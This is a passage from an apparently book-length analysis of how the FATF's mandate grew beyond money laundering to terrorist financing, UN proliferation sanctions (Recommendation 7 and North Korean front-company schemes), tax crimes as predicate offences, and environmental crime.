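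The FATF later widened Recommendation 5 in other ways, through amendments listed with its current standards (FATF, 2012). A 2015 amendment, which follows Security Council Resolution 2178, asks countries to criminalise paying for someone to travel abroad to fight for or train with terrorists. A 2016 amendment extended the offence from funds to other assets, including oil.

Officials had agreed in two days on the FATF standard that states should criminalise support for terrorists even without a link to an attack, but this duty became binding on all states only on 28 March 2019, when the Security Council adopted Resolution 2462. The resolution requires every state to be able to punish, as a serious crime, the provision of funds, resources or services for the benefit of terrorist groups or individual terrorists "for any purpose", even without a link to a specific terrorist act. Marshall Billingslea,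 then the FATF's president, wrote in its anniversary history that members had now secured an FATF principle "as binding international law".

The case for the wider offence is that a terrorist group uses the same money for food and explosives. Billingslea told the Council that groups need money to maintain themselves and grow as well as to carry out attacks. Prosecutors are also rarely able to trace a donation to a particular bomb, so a law that required such proof would catch few donors.

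But aid organisations had good reason to worry. Kenya's representative complained in the same debate that al-Shabaab, an al-Qaeda affiliate, was extorting "taxes" from humanitarian aid in Somalia. A charity that pays this "tax" to get a food lorry through has given money to terrorists, whatever its motives. The observer for the Red Cross warned that counter-terrorism laws and sanctions "can criminalize and restrict humanitarian action". Letta Tayler of Human Rights Watch, quoted by FIDH (2019), a federation of human rights groups, raised the same concern about food and medicine for civilians in areas controlled by armed extremists. The Council did demand that counter-terrorism measures comply with humanitarian law, but individual governments have to turn that into protection for aid workers.

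Seven years later, in June 2026, the FATF dealt with part of the problem by adding the Security Council's humanitarian exemption to Recommendation 6. The exemption protects the money, goods and services needed for aid and basic human needs. It comes from resolutions 2664 and 2761; The Statesman's *FATF revises terror-funding sanctions rules, brings humanitarian exemptions into focus* also lists Resolution 2615. Banks should therefore have less reason to fear that they are breaching a freeze when they handle a payment for food relief in an area controlled by a listed group.

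The amendment applies to sanctions and leaves the criminal offence in Recommendation 5 unchanged. An aid worker whose payment is exempt from sanctions could still be charged with financing terrorism, unless her country's law also protects her from that charge.

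## Proliferation financing, from UN sanctions to Recommendation 7

The FATF's third purpose is to counter proliferation financing, the funding of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programmes. The money usually belongs to a government, above all North Korea's. As with terrorist financing, the UN Security Council acted first. The FATF followed Resolution 1373 within five weeks in 2001, but it took more than five years to write a standard based on the Council's sanctions against weapons programmes.

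### From the UN resolutions to a FATF standard

FATF guidance from 2018 distinguishes two ways the Security Council has approached weapons proliferation. In Resolution 1540 of 2004, the Council told all states to keep non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, from taking part in proliferation. In 2006 it turned to particular countries, adopting Resolution 1718 after North Korea's first nuclear test and Resolution 1737 after Iran refused to stop enriching uranium. Under these country resolutions, the Council and its committees name people and companies whose assets every state must freeze.

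Resolution 1540 has no list of names for a bank to check its customers against, so a bank trying to apply it would have to work out what each payment was for.

The FATF studied proliferation financing for several years before it set any rules. Its *Complex Proliferation Financing and Sanctions Evasion Schemes* (2025) mentions a 2008 survey of methods and a 2010 paper on policy options. The 2010 paper defined proliferation financing broadly, to include paying for the manufacture, transport or brokering of weapons of mass destruction and related materials "in contravention of national laws or, where applicable, international obligations". Under that definition, financing a shipment that broke one country's export law could count as proliferation financing.

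The rule the FATF adopted in February 2012 was much narrower. Under Recommendation 7, countries should apply targeted financial sanctions "to comply with United Nations Security Council resolutions" against proliferation. They have to freeze the assets of people and companies that the Council or its committees have named, and make sure nobody gives them funds.

The April 2012 mandate has the same limit. Clause 3(g), in the text published by Oxford Public International Law, tasks the FATF with helping countries carry out the financial provisions of the UN's non-proliferation resolutions and assessing how well they do so. The mandate listed proliferation among the FATF's tasks but not among its stated objectives. In its anniversary history, the FATF nevertheless dates the expansion of its mandate to 2012 and names Iran and North Korea as sources of the threat.

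### What a bank has to do

The Caribbean Financial Action Task Force, one of the nine regional bodies, reproduces an early version of the rule and its official explanation in CFATF's *Recommendation 7*. When the UN lists a name, the government should tell banks immediately. A bank that holds the person's money then has to:

- freeze it without delay and without warning the customer;
- refuse to make any funds available to the person, directly or indirectly, unless the authorities have licensed the payment;
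- report to the authorities what it has frozen and any transactions the person attempted.

A frozen account can keep earning interest, but the interest is frozen too. Someone whose account was frozen because they share a name with a listed person should regain access once the authorities have confirmed the mistake. A listed person can ask to be removed through the Focal Point, a UN office that receives such requests, but the Ombudsperson has no role in these cases.

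The bank has no discretion over any of this. When it looks for money laundering, it can give the café owner more or less attention depending on how risky she seems. But if her name is on the UN's North Korea list, it has to freeze her funds, whether she has €5 or €5 million.

In October 2020, in response to a G20 call the year before, the FATF (2020) announced that countries and firms must also assess the risk that someone will breach, evade or fail to apply these freezes, and take measures to match that risk. A bank that finances shipping in East Asia, for example, should identify which customers might be acting for a listed company and check them more closely. The duty also applies to virtual asset companies and to certain businesses outside finance, such as company-formation agents. The FATF left the freezing rule as strict as before, so a firm that judges its risk to be low must still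 freeze the assets of every listed person or company it finds.

### How the Foreign Trade Bank paid its suppliers

A list works well against people who use their own names. North Korea's Foreign Trade Bank, the country's main foreign-exchange bank, is on the UN list, so it cannot openly pay a supplier in dollars. In May 2020 American authorities unsealed charges against more than 30 people who had allegedly helped it to do so secretly. The FATF summarises the case, in which a purchase went roughly as follows:

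1. Staff at a covert branch of the bank, often in a Chinese city, worked with local facilitators to set up a company. The network had more than 250 of these front companies, in Austria, China, Kuwait, Libya, the Marshall Islands, Russia and Thailand.
2. The company ordered goods, such as refined petroleum or electronics. If the goods had to be shipped, the contract and invoice gave a false destination and a false final user.
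3. The company paid the seller in dollars. The payment passed through an American correspondent bank, which handles payments for other banks and usually does not know their customers.
4. A coded payment reference let the bank's headquarters in North Korea keep track of what the money had paid for.
5. If a seller became suspicious of the company, the staff set up another one and carried on.

According to the charges, correspondent banks processed at least $2.5 billion this way.

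Even if every bank along the route had checked the names on a payment against the UN list, neither would have matched, because the buyer was a newly formed company and the seller may have been an honest business. The freeze did apply to the money, because it covers funds that a listed bank owns or controls, but nothing on the list linked the company to the Foreign Trade Bank. Adding all 250 companies to the list would have helped only until the staff registered new ones.

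Ordinary identity checks might not have helped much either. The Foreign Trade Bank and another North Korean bank set up some of their front companies in the names of Chinese citizens with accounts at Chinese banks. A clerk who checked one of these citizens' passports would have learned the person's real name but not who controlled the money. The Chinese bank needed to identify the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls a company, but the network was hiding that person's identity.

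Name-matching also produces many false alarms, because software has to allow for aliases, different spellings and names that sound alike. Staff then spend time clearing innocent customers while the front companies' payments go through without an alert.

When banks did catch a case, it was mostly because they noticed unusual transactions. In Nigeria, a financial institution reported transactions that seemed unreasonably large, totalling more than €616,000. The report led the authorities to insurance companies they suspected of working for North Korea's state insurer through a diplomat's spouse. Of the firms that answered the FATF's public consultation, 67% mentioned monitoring transactions as good practice for detecting evasion, while 50% mentioned checking names against sanctions lists.

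None of this works if the bank itself takes part in the scheme. In 2024 the United States sanctioned MRB Bank, in the Russian-occupied Georgian region of South Ossetia, for secretly opening accounts for the Foreign Trade Bank and another listed North Korean bank. Couriers delivered millions of dollars and roubles in cash, and some of the accounts were used to pay for Russian fuel. The United States said Russia's central bank had orchestrated the scheme.

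### Should the rule go beyond UN lists?

Recommendation 7 covers only part of what the Security Council has required. The FATF's 2021 guidance limits the recommendation to targeted financial sanctions and excludes Resolution 1540. In 2020, the FATF also excluded activity-based prohibitions, which ban financing a type of activity, such as supplying missile parts, no matter who is paying.

Many FATF members go beyond Recommendation 7 in their domestic measures. When the FATF collected cases for its 2025 study, many countries named Iran and Russia as proliferation threats, although neither was then under UN proliferation sanctions. The FATF included these cases but repeatedly stated that it was not changing Recommendation 7 or endorsing any country's own sanctions.

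A French case illustrates the argument for a wider rule. Two French companies bought electronic components and resold them through an intermediary to a Russian company that supplied the defence sector. The United States sanctioned the two companies and their owner, but France and the EU did not. French officials therefore needed another legal basis for restricting the money, and relied on their suspicion that the Russian company still controlled one of the firms. They warned that gaps between sanctions lists give owners a chance to move their money abroad, and wanted governments to coordinate their listings.

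The main argument against the FATF rating countries on how they enforce American or European sanctions is that those sanctions bind only people within the issuing jurisdiction's reach, while a Security Council decision binds every state. China and India are FATF members and have not joined Western sanctions on Russia. Rating them on enforcing those sanctions would hold them to a policy they have rejected. The FATF would probably struggle to reach consensus on such a rule anyway.

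A rule based on the goods would be fairer in that respect, but banks would find it hard to apply. Dual-use goods have both civilian and military uses, and a wire transfer carries little information about what the buyer is paying for. In 2020 Indian customs officers seized a ship bound for Pakistan and found misdeclared autoclaves, pressure vessels that can be used to make missile motors. The officers could inspect the cargo, but a bank would usually have had only the false paperwork.

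The United States has meanwhile extended its own measures. According to *Treasury Sanctions A7 Network, a Russian-Tied Shadow Banking Web Used by Iran* (2026), the A7 Network uses companies built to disguise payments for sanctioned customers as ordinary trade. The network claimed to have processed $91.5 billion by January 2026. In the same campaign, the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Operation Economic Outcast Targets UAE Branches of Pakistan-Based Bank* announced a proposal to cut off the Emirati branches of United Bank Limited over Iranian money. A payment through A7 for an Iranian company on the UN list would fall under Recommendation 7. The same payment for a Russian company under American sanctions would not, though the bank might see no difference between the two.

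### Few countries do it well

The June 2025 study also contains the FATF's ratings of how countries apply Recommendation 7. Assessors had evaluated 194 countries and territories by April 2025. On paper, 26 (13%) were fully compliant, 79 were largely compliant, and 89 were partially compliant or not compliant.

The FATF rated only 16% of countries and territories as highly or substantially effective in practice. The share was 45% among the 38 that are FATF members and 10% among the other 156.

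These ratings measure how well governments carry out the UN's freezes. They don't measure how much money governments keep from weapons programmes. A small country that does no business with North Korea may have few results to show an assessor. North Korea works through companies in third countries, so a country that doesn't trade with it directly may still be at risk. Several governments cited distance or a lack of trade as reasons for thinking their risk was low, and the FATF accepted that these can be good reasons. Nearly half of the countries that answered the FATF's questionnaire did not check whether they had any weaknesses, and another six concluded that they had none. The ratings do not yet reflect the 2020 duty to assess risk, which the FATF is checking only in the current round of evaluations.

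The number of countries hosting North Korean bankers fell from 14 in 2016 to four, partly because governments enforced the sanctions. But more than 50 of these bankers were still working abroad in mid-2024, although the Security Council had told states to expel them. North Korea has also found ways to raise money that depend less on banks. In February 2025 it stole $1.5 billion from ByBit, a virtual asset company, which is more than half of what the Foreign Trade Bank's front companies had allegedly moved through the United States. The weapons programme has continued, with 11 intercontinental missile launches between 2021 and October 2024.

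### North Korea loses its monitors

Until 2024, a UN panel of experts investigated breaches of the North Korea sanctions and reported twice a year. The panel's mandate ended after Russia vetoed its renewal. The sanctions stayed in force, so banks still had to freeze the assets of the same people and organizations.

But banks and governments lost much of their information about how North Korea evades the freezes. Many countries had based their risk assessments on the panel's reports, and the FATF still expects them to assess the risk. In *High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action* (2025), the statement that keeps North Korea and Iran on its black list, the FATF complained that reliable information had become harder to get.

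The UN's North Korea list is also out of date. According to the FATF, the UN had not added a name to it in almost a decade, while the Foreign Trade Bank's staff could replace a front company whenever a seller became suspicious. A bank that checks only the UN list is therefore looking mainly for names that North Korea has had years to stop using.

The FATF has suggested updating its own study regularly, partly to make up for the missing reports of a UN panel that the Security Council failed to renew. It would then be doing some of the panel's work without any change to the Recommendations, and nobody seems to have planned this.

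### Iran leaves the rule and comes back

In 2015, Security Council Resolution 2231 endorsed a deal in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The remaining UN asset freezes connected with the programme ended in October 2023. Recommendation 7 then stopped applying to Iran, though some countries kept their own freezes. Iran Daily's *Iran calls for its removal from FATF recommendations* reports that the finance minister, Ehsan Khandouzi, wrote to ask the FATF to remove Iran's name from the text.

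That changed on the evening of 27 September 2025, New York time, when the UN's earlier sanctions came back into force under a procedure in Resolution 2231. The FATF's *Update Re application of UN Security Council Resolutions related to Iran* lists six resolutions that apply again and confirms that Recommendation 7 covers them. The FATF made only minor changes to the references in its texts. Recommendation 7 refers to whatever UN sanctions are current, so its scope changed without a decision by the FATF.

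Banks had to react quickly when the EU reimposed its sanctions, including asset freezes, on 29 September. In *Sanctions against Iran reimposed* (2025), Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA, told the firms it oversees to take account of the sanctions. Little probably changed in practice for countries that had kept national freezes on Iran. Others had to start freezing Iranian assets again, and FATF assessors can mark them down if they do not. The duty to assess risk also widened, because the FATF defines proliferation-financing risk as the risk of breaching or evading the freezes under Recommendation 7.

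### A new purpose, but mostly old duties

Taking on proliferation financing was mission creep for the FATF. The G7 had asked it to look at money laundering, and a weapons programme need not involve any money from crime. North Korea, for example, sells wigs and false eyelashes abroad, which UN sanctions do not prohibit. If a listed company ends up with the proceeds, a bank must still freeze them. The purpose is to stop governments from building weapons, which is very different from recovering drug dealers' profits.

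States, however, took on few new obligations in 2012, because the Security Council had already ordered them to freeze the assets of the people and companies it named. The FATF added inspections, published ratings and possible grey-listing. It kept closer to UN requirements here than it had on terrorist financing, where it asked states to criminalise support for terrorist groups more than 17 years before the Council required it.

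The 2020 amendment is harder to describe as enforcement, since the FATF itself called the risk-assessment duties new. These duties support the UN freezes, and firms can fit them into their existing compliance work. But a company with no listed customers now has to examine whether it might unknowingly take one on. That is more than the freezing rule required, though it is reasonable given how the Foreign Trade Bank operated.

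The link to UN sanctions has also kept Recommendation 7 from growing steadily. The rule shrank in 2023, when the freezes on Iran ended, whereas a predicate offence stays on the list until someone decides to remove it. It is uncertain how long the link will keep limiting the rule's growth. In its 2025 study, the FATF suggested considering an official definition of proliferation financing within five years, because differences between countries were hindering investigations. If it chose something like its broad 2010 definition, members who want the rule to cover national sanctions and dual-use trade would have a much stronger case.

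## Tax crimes as money-laundering offences since 2012

When the FATF took on proliferation financing in February 2012, it also added tax crimes to the predicate offences that every country has to recognise. This only raised the number of designated categories from 20 to 21, but it reversed a decision by the FATF's founders, who had considered tax in 1989 and agreed to leave it out.

### Why governments kept tax apart

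President François Mitterrand of France, who hosted the 1989 summit, wanted the task force to tackle tax havens and economic crime more generally. Switzerland agreed to join only after the other countries assured it that tax was not part of the negotiations. GCFFC's *The History of Fighting Financial Crime* describes the task force's initial goal as tackling drug money in countries with large financial centres, and "not necessarily the fight against tax havens".

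The Swiss had an obvious interest in this. Their banks promised secrecy, and Swiss law treated hiding income from the tax office as much less serious than forging documents to do so. A foreign tax office that suspected a customer only of not declaring an account could usually expect no help.

Other countries also treated tax as a special case. Courts traditionally refused to enforce another state's tax laws, and many treaties on criminal cases let a government refuse help with "fiscal" (tax) offences. The Council of Europe's 1990 convention on laundering still allowed this. Governments saw tax as a matter of national policy, and a country without a wealth tax had little reason to help its neighbour collect one. The UN's conventions on organised crime (2000) and corruption (2003) narrowed the exception by barring states from refusing legal assistance solely because a case also involved tax,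 but neither specifically required states to treat tax evasion as a predicate offence.

The special treatment of tax also gave launderers an excuse. Suppose a banker asks a customer why his money has passed through three offshore companies, and the customer hints that he is evading tax. If tax offences are not predicate offences, the banker can decide there is nothing to report, even if the money came from cocaine. The British minister Helen Liddell (1998), in *1998 Speech on Money Laundering*, called this a potential loophole for criminals who "masquerade as tax-dodgers".

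### From closing a loophole to adding an offence

In May 1998 the G7 finance ministers proposed that banks should have to report a suspected crime even if they thought tax was involved. They also proposed that the authorities receiving these reports should be free, as far as possible, to pass them on to tax offices at home and abroad (G7, 1998). The ministers wanted both to catch launderers who used tax as an excuse to avoid being reported and to collect more tax. They made the proposal in a passage on tax competition, just after endorsing work on tax havens by the OECD, which houses the FATF's secretariat.

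In 1999 the FATF adopted the first idea in a note on its reporting rule. Banks should report suspicious transactions "regardless of whether they are also thought to involve tax matters". This addressed bankers who suspected drug money but used tax as a reason not to report it. It did little about bankers who believed a customer was only evading tax, because countries still did not all have to treat tax evasion alone as a predicate offence.

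Banks opposed treating tax crimes as money-laundering offences. In 1998 the European Banking Federation told the European Commission that tax offences were less serious than organised crime, that tax fraud produced no identifiable asset for a bank to detect, and that reporting every tax-related suspicion would violate customers' privacy. The FATF left tax crimes off its 2003 list of such offences.

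The financial crisis left governments in need of revenue and voters angry with banks. In April 2009 G20 leaders threatened sanctions against tax havens and declared that "the era of banking secrecy is over". The FATF began reviewing its Recommendations that year, and in 2010 it asked for views on making tax crimes a predicate offence.

Financial firms and professional bodies were divided. Many warned that their staff had no training in tax law, least of all foreign tax law, and could not reliably tell illegal evasion from legal avoidance. They said a bank might then report every customer who dealt with a low-tax country. Campaign groups replied that a bank only had to report its suspicion, not judge whether a customer had broken tax law. The FATF said it had met the concerns by limiting the change to serious tax crimes.

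The FATF's new glossary entry reads "tax crimes (related to direct taxes and indirect taxes)". Direct taxes include income tax, and indirect taxes include value added tax (VAT). The FATF did not define a tax crime or say how much money makes one serious, so each country decides. In a statement published by Global Witness (2012), a coalition of campaigners welcomed the change as "a powerful tool" for prosecutors.

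Many countries treated tax offences as predicate offences for money laundering before the FATF's 2012 revision. They included at least twelve in Europe, among them Britain, France, Germany and Italy, and the members of the FATF's regional body in West Africa. The revision mattered most to countries that had kept tax offences separate from money laundering, above all Switzerland.

### How much of the money is criminal?

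Suppose a trader earns €100,000 from an honest business. He pays it into his bank account during the year and leaves it off his tax return the following spring. The tax rate is 30%, so he evades €30,000 in tax. If he had earned the money by selling heroin, all €100,000 would be proceeds of crime, but it is much less clear what the proceeds of his tax evasion are.

One possible answer is that there are none. The trader had €100,000 before he sent in the false return and €100,000 afterwards. The UN's corruption convention defines proceeds as property "derived from or obtained" through an offence, and he obtained his money by trading. This was the banking federation's point about the missing asset. But if countries accepted it, they would exclude undeclared income from the laundering offence altogether, which can hardly be what the FATF meant by crimes related to direct taxes. (The problem does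 not arise if he claims a VAT refund for goods he never bought, because then the state pays him money that he gets only through fraud.)

The more usual answer is €30,000, because his crime was keeping money he owed to the state. Britain's Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 gives the same figure because it treats a person who gains a financial advantage from a crime as having obtained a sum of the same value. But it is hard to tell which €30,000 of his money is criminal. If he sends €20,000 to his sister, she may have received criminal money, honest money or some of each.

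That difficulty is the best argument for treating the whole €100,000 as tainted. The British act also covers property that represents the benefit from a crime "in whole or part", so a prosecutor can argue that all the undeclared money is criminal property because the unpaid tax is mixed into it. But €100,000 is more than three times the €30,000 the trader gained. A court can avoid the worst of this problem by convicting him, or a sister who knew, of handling the mixed fund and confiscating only the €30,000.

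The timing is also awkward for the bank, which is supposed to report suspicious deposits promptly even though the crime may happen months later. When the trader deposits his takings, he has not yet filed a false return and may still intend to file an honest one.

*Tax evasion and money laundering* makes the more basic objection that tax evasion does not meet the conditions for a standard predicate offence. A heroin dealer earns money and then disguises where it came from, whereas a tax evader saves tax by hiding money. If hiding it also counts as laundering the tax saved, everyone who evades tax launders money in the same act. The paper also concludes that treating tax evasion as a standard predicate offence could cause problems in practice.

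This is a good objection to charging the trader twice for one false return. It is weaker if he later moves the €30,000 through a shell company to hide it from investigators, because that is a further act. Legislators could require such an act before prosecutors add a laundering charge in a tax case, but under the broad treaty wording that several FATF members adopted, possessing the proceeds can be enough.

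### Switzerland, Singapore and the European Union

Swiss law did not meet the new standard. By then a predicate offence had to be a felony, punishable by more than three years in prison. Mondaq's *Tax fraud and big crime* explains that Swiss tax offences were in principle not felonies. The government could make some tax offences felonies or write an exception to the felony requirement.

In 2013, the Swiss Federal Council proposed making tax fraud a felony when the undeclared income or assets came to at least 600,000 Swiss francs. According to the Council's *Revised FATF recommendations* (2013), most participants in the consultation that ended in July welcomed the overall package. But the responses also led the government to drop the new tax offence, according to the law firm Bär & Karrer. In December, the government proposed instead to make existing tax fraud a predicate offence if the tax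 evaded exceeded 200,000 francs in a tax period.

The Federal Council said that figure would keep minor cases from overwhelming the country's reporting office, and that the FATF would not accept a higher one. Parliament still raised it to 300,000 francs in an act of 12 December 2014. At a tax rate of 30%, someone would have to hide more than a million francs in one tax period to exceed that threshold. A person who hid 900,000 francs a year for five years would evade 1.35 million francs in total but stay under the threshold every year.

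As well as evading more than the threshold amount, the person must have used forged documents or deliberately deceived the tax authorities. According to Comsure, evasion of foreign taxes counts only if the conduct would be tax fraud under the Swiss definition, it is a crime in the other country, and the tax evaded there exceeds the same threshold. The rule took effect on 1 January 2016 and does not cover earlier offences.

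The high threshold reduces the number of reports banks must file but makes the remaining decisions harder. Bär & Karrer (2015) warned that banks would have to work out when the evasion took place, whether it exceeded 300,000 francs and how Swiss law would classify an offence against a foreign tax. A Swiss bank can normally see a customer's balance but doesn't have his foreign tax return.

Singapore, another banking centre with many foreign customers, acted sooner and set no minimum amount. From 1 July 2013 it treated wilful or fraudulent evasion of its income tax or goods and services tax as a predicate offence. In 2014 it extended the rule to serious foreign tax offences, including those involving types of tax that Singapore did not levy.

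The EU put tax crimes into its Fourth Anti-Money Laundering Directive of 2015, which member states had to apply by June 2017. The directive covered tax crimes as each state defined them, provided they met the penalty threshold the FATF had set in 2003, such as a maximum sentence of more than one year. Cardoso (2020), in *Tax Crimes as Predicate Offences under the EU Sixth Anti-Money Laundering Directive*, criticises the 2015 directive for leaving some tax crimes out. A later directive on criminal law, which member states had to apply by December 2020, included tax crimes whatever the sentence but still relied on national definitions.

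| | Applied from | Which tax offences count | Would the trader's €30,000 count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | January 2016 | Fraud involving more than 300,000 francs of tax in one period | No |
| Singapore | July 2013 | Wilful or fraudulent evasion | Yes, if he acted wilfully |
| EU | June 2017 (deadline) | Tax crimes under national law, at first only above a penalty threshold | Depends on the member state |

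The EU's laws have not produced uniform rules even among its members. *Shedding light inside the black box of implementation* (Rossel, Unger and Ferwerda, 2022) tries to explain why countries implemented the 2015 directive so differently, and points out that countries can copy a directive perfectly into national law and still apply it differently.

### From the bank to the tax office

A bank normally reports its suspicions to the financial intelligence unit, which can pass the report to the authority that investigates tax crimes. In 1998 Britain created such a link by placing an officer of the Inland Revenue, its tax authority, in the police unit that analysed the reports. According to a Treasury press release in the G8 Information Centre's *G7 Initiative on Harmful Tax Competition* (1998), laundering intelligence would then reach the Inland Revenue "for the first time".

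The trader's case shows why tax officials want these reports. His bank can see that €100,000 has passed through the account of a business that expected to take in €20,000, but it doesn't know what he told the tax office. The tax office has his return but may not know about the account. An official with both can quickly find the discrepancy. Banks are therefore better placed to help with tax evasion than with terrorist financing, where the missing fact is often what somebody intends to do.

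The OECD's *Fighting Tax Crime* reports that virtually all the countries it surveyed saw practical benefits from making tax crimes predicate offences. They most often mentioned better cooperation between agencies. Many reported better access to information, including more suspicious transaction reports, and some reported more prosecutions. All the surveyed countries except Honduras had made the change.

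This is fairly weak evidence of success, because the agencies were judging a reform that gave them more information and powers. The OECD's chapter gives no figures for how many reports tax investigators used or how much tax they recovered. *Taxing Crime*, a World Bank guide, also describes wider scope for convictions and better international cooperation, but cites the OECD for both. The claim about cooperation is easy to believe, since tax investigators can now use channels built for laundering cases to ask another country for evidence.

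Wider access could also change what the reports are for. The OECD has studied how tax offices use them for civil as well as criminal purposes. A bank might report the trader on suspicion of a serious crime, and the tax office might then use the report to correct an ordinary mistake in his return. The bank is not allowed to warn him, so he would have no chance to explain the deposits before it reported him. The G7 ministers seem to have seen some danger in sharing reports, as they asked that tax authorities use them in a way that "does not undermine the effectiveness of anti-money laundering systems".

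Prosecutors also gain a fallback. If they cannot prove that a man sold drugs, they may still be able to prove that he had a large income and declared none of it. American prosecutors convicted Al Capone of tax evasion in 1931 for much the same reason. When tax crime is a predicate offence, prosecutors can add a laundering charge. This helps against well-protected criminals, but a court may give someone a heavier sentence because of crimes that nobody has proved.

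### An aim the founders had turned down

In its anniversary history, the FATF names terrorist financing and proliferation financing as expansions of its mandate, but not tax crimes. That is right in legal form, since the FATF only added tax crimes to its list of offences. But the purpose changed, because banks now help governments collect tax on money that customers may have earned honestly, an aim the founders had agreed not to pursue.

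Still, there are good reasons for the change. Tax evasion costs honest taxpayers money, and people who hide large sums use the same shell companies and secretive banks as other criminals. The old exemption also protected launderers who could plausibly explain their transactions as tax matters. The 1999 note removed only part of that protection, and making serious evasion reportable in itself went much further. The case is weakest for small sums, where the state could usually send a tax bill with a penalty instead.

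Countries that neglect tax crime now risk a place on the FATF's grey list as well as a poor mark for technical compliance. Tax evasion was among the reasons the FATF grey-listed Malta in June 2021, according to *Indicators of Tax-Related ML*, by the accountancy firm Forvis Mazars.

Money-laundering investigators may soon get easier access to tax data. Under the OECD's common reporting standard, tax authorities exchange details each year of accounts held by each other's residents, and banks can use their anti-laundering checks to work out who controls an account. The Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, wants the EU to open this data to the authorities that prevent, investigate and prosecute money laundering. Investigators would then receive, as evidence of crime, details that banks first collected to keep out criminals and later passed on for tax purposes.

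## Environmental crime, trafficking, fraud and sanctions evasion

Tax crimes were the last category the FATF added to its list of predicate offences. The FATF's table of amendments to its standards records only one later change to the list, a clarification of "environmental crime" in October 2021. Banks have still had to learn about illegal gold mines, trafficked workers and scam compounds, because the FATF can draw attention to a crime without changing the list.

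### How a subject reaches a bank

A change to the Recommendations has the most force, because assessors check whether countries have adopted it.

The FATF also publishes studies of how criminals launder particular kinds of money, usually with a list of warning signs. A study creates no duty by itself, but firms have to assess their risks under Recommendation 1, and a bank that has ignored a risk the FATF described will struggle to persuade its supervisor that it has assessed its risks. The US Treasury (2026) presented the latest studies as a way to help private firms assess risk. National authorities also pass the warnings on. Singapore gives its dealers in precious stones a list of warning signs, which includes suppliers who cannot explain where a stone came from. The *Illegal Wildlife Trade Bulletin* (2026), published by the Egmont Group, a network of financial intelligence units, still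 cites the FATF's 2020 wildlife study.

Finally, ministers and FATF presidents set priorities, which influence what the FATF studies next and may lead to changes in the Recommendations. Delegates agreed on the priorities for 2026 to 2028 at the February 2026 plenary and then sent them to ministers for endorsement (FATF, 2026), so the officials who carry out the priorities also drafted them.

| Subject | What the FATF did | Was it already within the rules? |
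|---|---|---|
| Human trafficking | Study in 2018 | Yes, a designated category since 2003 |
| Wildlife trade | Study in 2020 | Yes, as environmental crime |
| Environmental crime | President's priority from 2020, study and clarified definition in 2021 | Yes, since 2003 |
| Online child sexual exploitation | Study in 2025 | Yes, as sexual exploitation, since 2003 |
| Fraud and scam compounds | Study, ministers' priority and president's programme in 2026 | Yes, as fraud, since 2003 |
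| Terrorist use of social media | Study approved in June 2026 | Yes, as terrorist financing, since 2001 |

The rules already covered every subject in the table, so only the emphasis changed, but that can still make a big difference to what a bank does. A man who pays strangers abroad small sums for livestreamed child abuse may look much like someone supporting relatives on his bank statement. The bank had to report him if it suspected the crime, but without advice on the pattern of payments, it had little chance of suspecting anything.

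### Environmental crime and its $281 billion

Germany made environmental crime a priority during its FATF presidency from 2020 to 2022. According to the FATF's *Environmental Crime* page, the FATF had already published a study of the wildlife trade, in which it asked every country to assess its laundering risks. The FATF's *Money Laundering from Environmental Crime* (2021) extended the work to illegal logging and land clearing, illegal mining and waste trafficking.

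The FATF put the proceeds of environmental crime at between $110 billion and $281 billion a year, a range it took from the *World Atlas of Illicit Flows*, which Interpol and two research organisations published in 2018. The range includes the wildlife trade, oil theft and crimes linked to illegal fishing. The estimate for forestry crime alone is $51 billion to $152 billion, and its uncertainty accounts for more than half of the gap between the low and high totals.

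The FATF warned that nobody could know the exact scale, because countries define these crimes differently and many don't collect the data. Its *Annual Report 2020-2021* soon dropped that caution, stating that criminals "launder up to USD 281 billion" a year, which keeps only the top of the range and treats all the proceeds as laundered. The Basel Institute on Governance's *Environmental crime data added to money laundering risk indicators*, which explains why the Institute added environmental crime to its index of countries' money-laundering risks, credits the range to the FATF.

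Many countries had done little about the money from environmental crime. Only 20 of the 44 that answered the FATF had considered it in their assessments of laundering risk. About half covered it in their laundering laws only because they treated all crimes, or all those above a penalty threshold, as predicate offences. Another 9%, including several major economies with large financial sectors, had not made it a predicate offence. Some countries punished environmental offences with fines of a few hundred dollars, which could put those offences below a penalty threshold.

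In an annex to the study, the FATF told banks and authorities what to look for. The signs include:

- large cash withdrawals in rural areas near illegal mines or logging sites;
- transfers from a country with gold smelters to a country that mines gold, followed almost at once by cash withdrawals;
- a new company that registers large gold exports and operates only briefly;
- a customer whose stated exports exceed what the region can supply;
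- forestry or mining officials with unexplained wealth;
- news reports that link a customer to environmental crime.

The FATF said that one sign alone might not justify suspicion. Some signs are quite good, such as an exporter selling more timber than the local forest could produce. That exporter needs to explain the excess, just as the café owner did. The sign about rural cash is much weaker, because a licensed mine in the same district may also need cash to pay its workers. The FATF acknowledged that many people in such places make a living from legal work that affects the environment and already struggle to get bank accounts. A bank that relied too heavily on the rural cash sign could deny them accounts.

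Criminals also mix illegal timber or gold with legal supplies early on, often at a sawmill or refinery. By the time a foreign importer pays, the bank sees an ordinary purchase from an ordinary business, and the importer may not know that some of the goods are illegal.

### Few reports, and cases that began elsewhere

Banks were reporting very little environmental crime when the FATF did its study. In one country with one of the highest deforestation rates, less than 1% of suspicious transaction reports from 2015 to 2019 concerned illegal logging or land clearing. In another, the share was 0.04% in 2019 and 2020, although the number of environmental crime investigations had grown about tenfold since 2018. A major financial centre in Southeast Asia had received fewer than 100 such reports, and most of those were prompted by news coverage, after journalists and campaigners had identified the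 suspects.

Most of the successful cases the FATF describes also began outside the banks. Italian tax inspectors found false invoices at a scrap-metal company. Brazilian investigators noticed an unexplained rise in timber passing through the port of Manaus, and later froze $10 million. American and Chilean police jointly investigated a gang that smuggled $80 million of gold to a Miami refinery.

Brazil's financial intelligence unit received reports that a group of hairdressers were moving more money than their businesses could account for and passing it straight on to illegal emerald miners. The miners and a professional criminal group were using hair imports to disguise payments for the stones. Investigators estimated the total at about $120 million.

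Banks' reports were more useful once investigators had a lead. In the Italian case, 90 reports helped identify 44 companies, and the authorities arrested 14 people and seized assets worth $9.5 million.

These figures predate the warning signs, so they cannot show whether the advice worked. There is some reason to doubt that it did. The Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime (GCFFC), a group of authorities, banks and campaigners, held a summit in October 2026. Its summit paper, *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026), still described environmental crime as under-recognised in risk assessments and laws. It also recommended treating environmental crimes as predicate offences, 23 years after the FATF first asked countries to do so.

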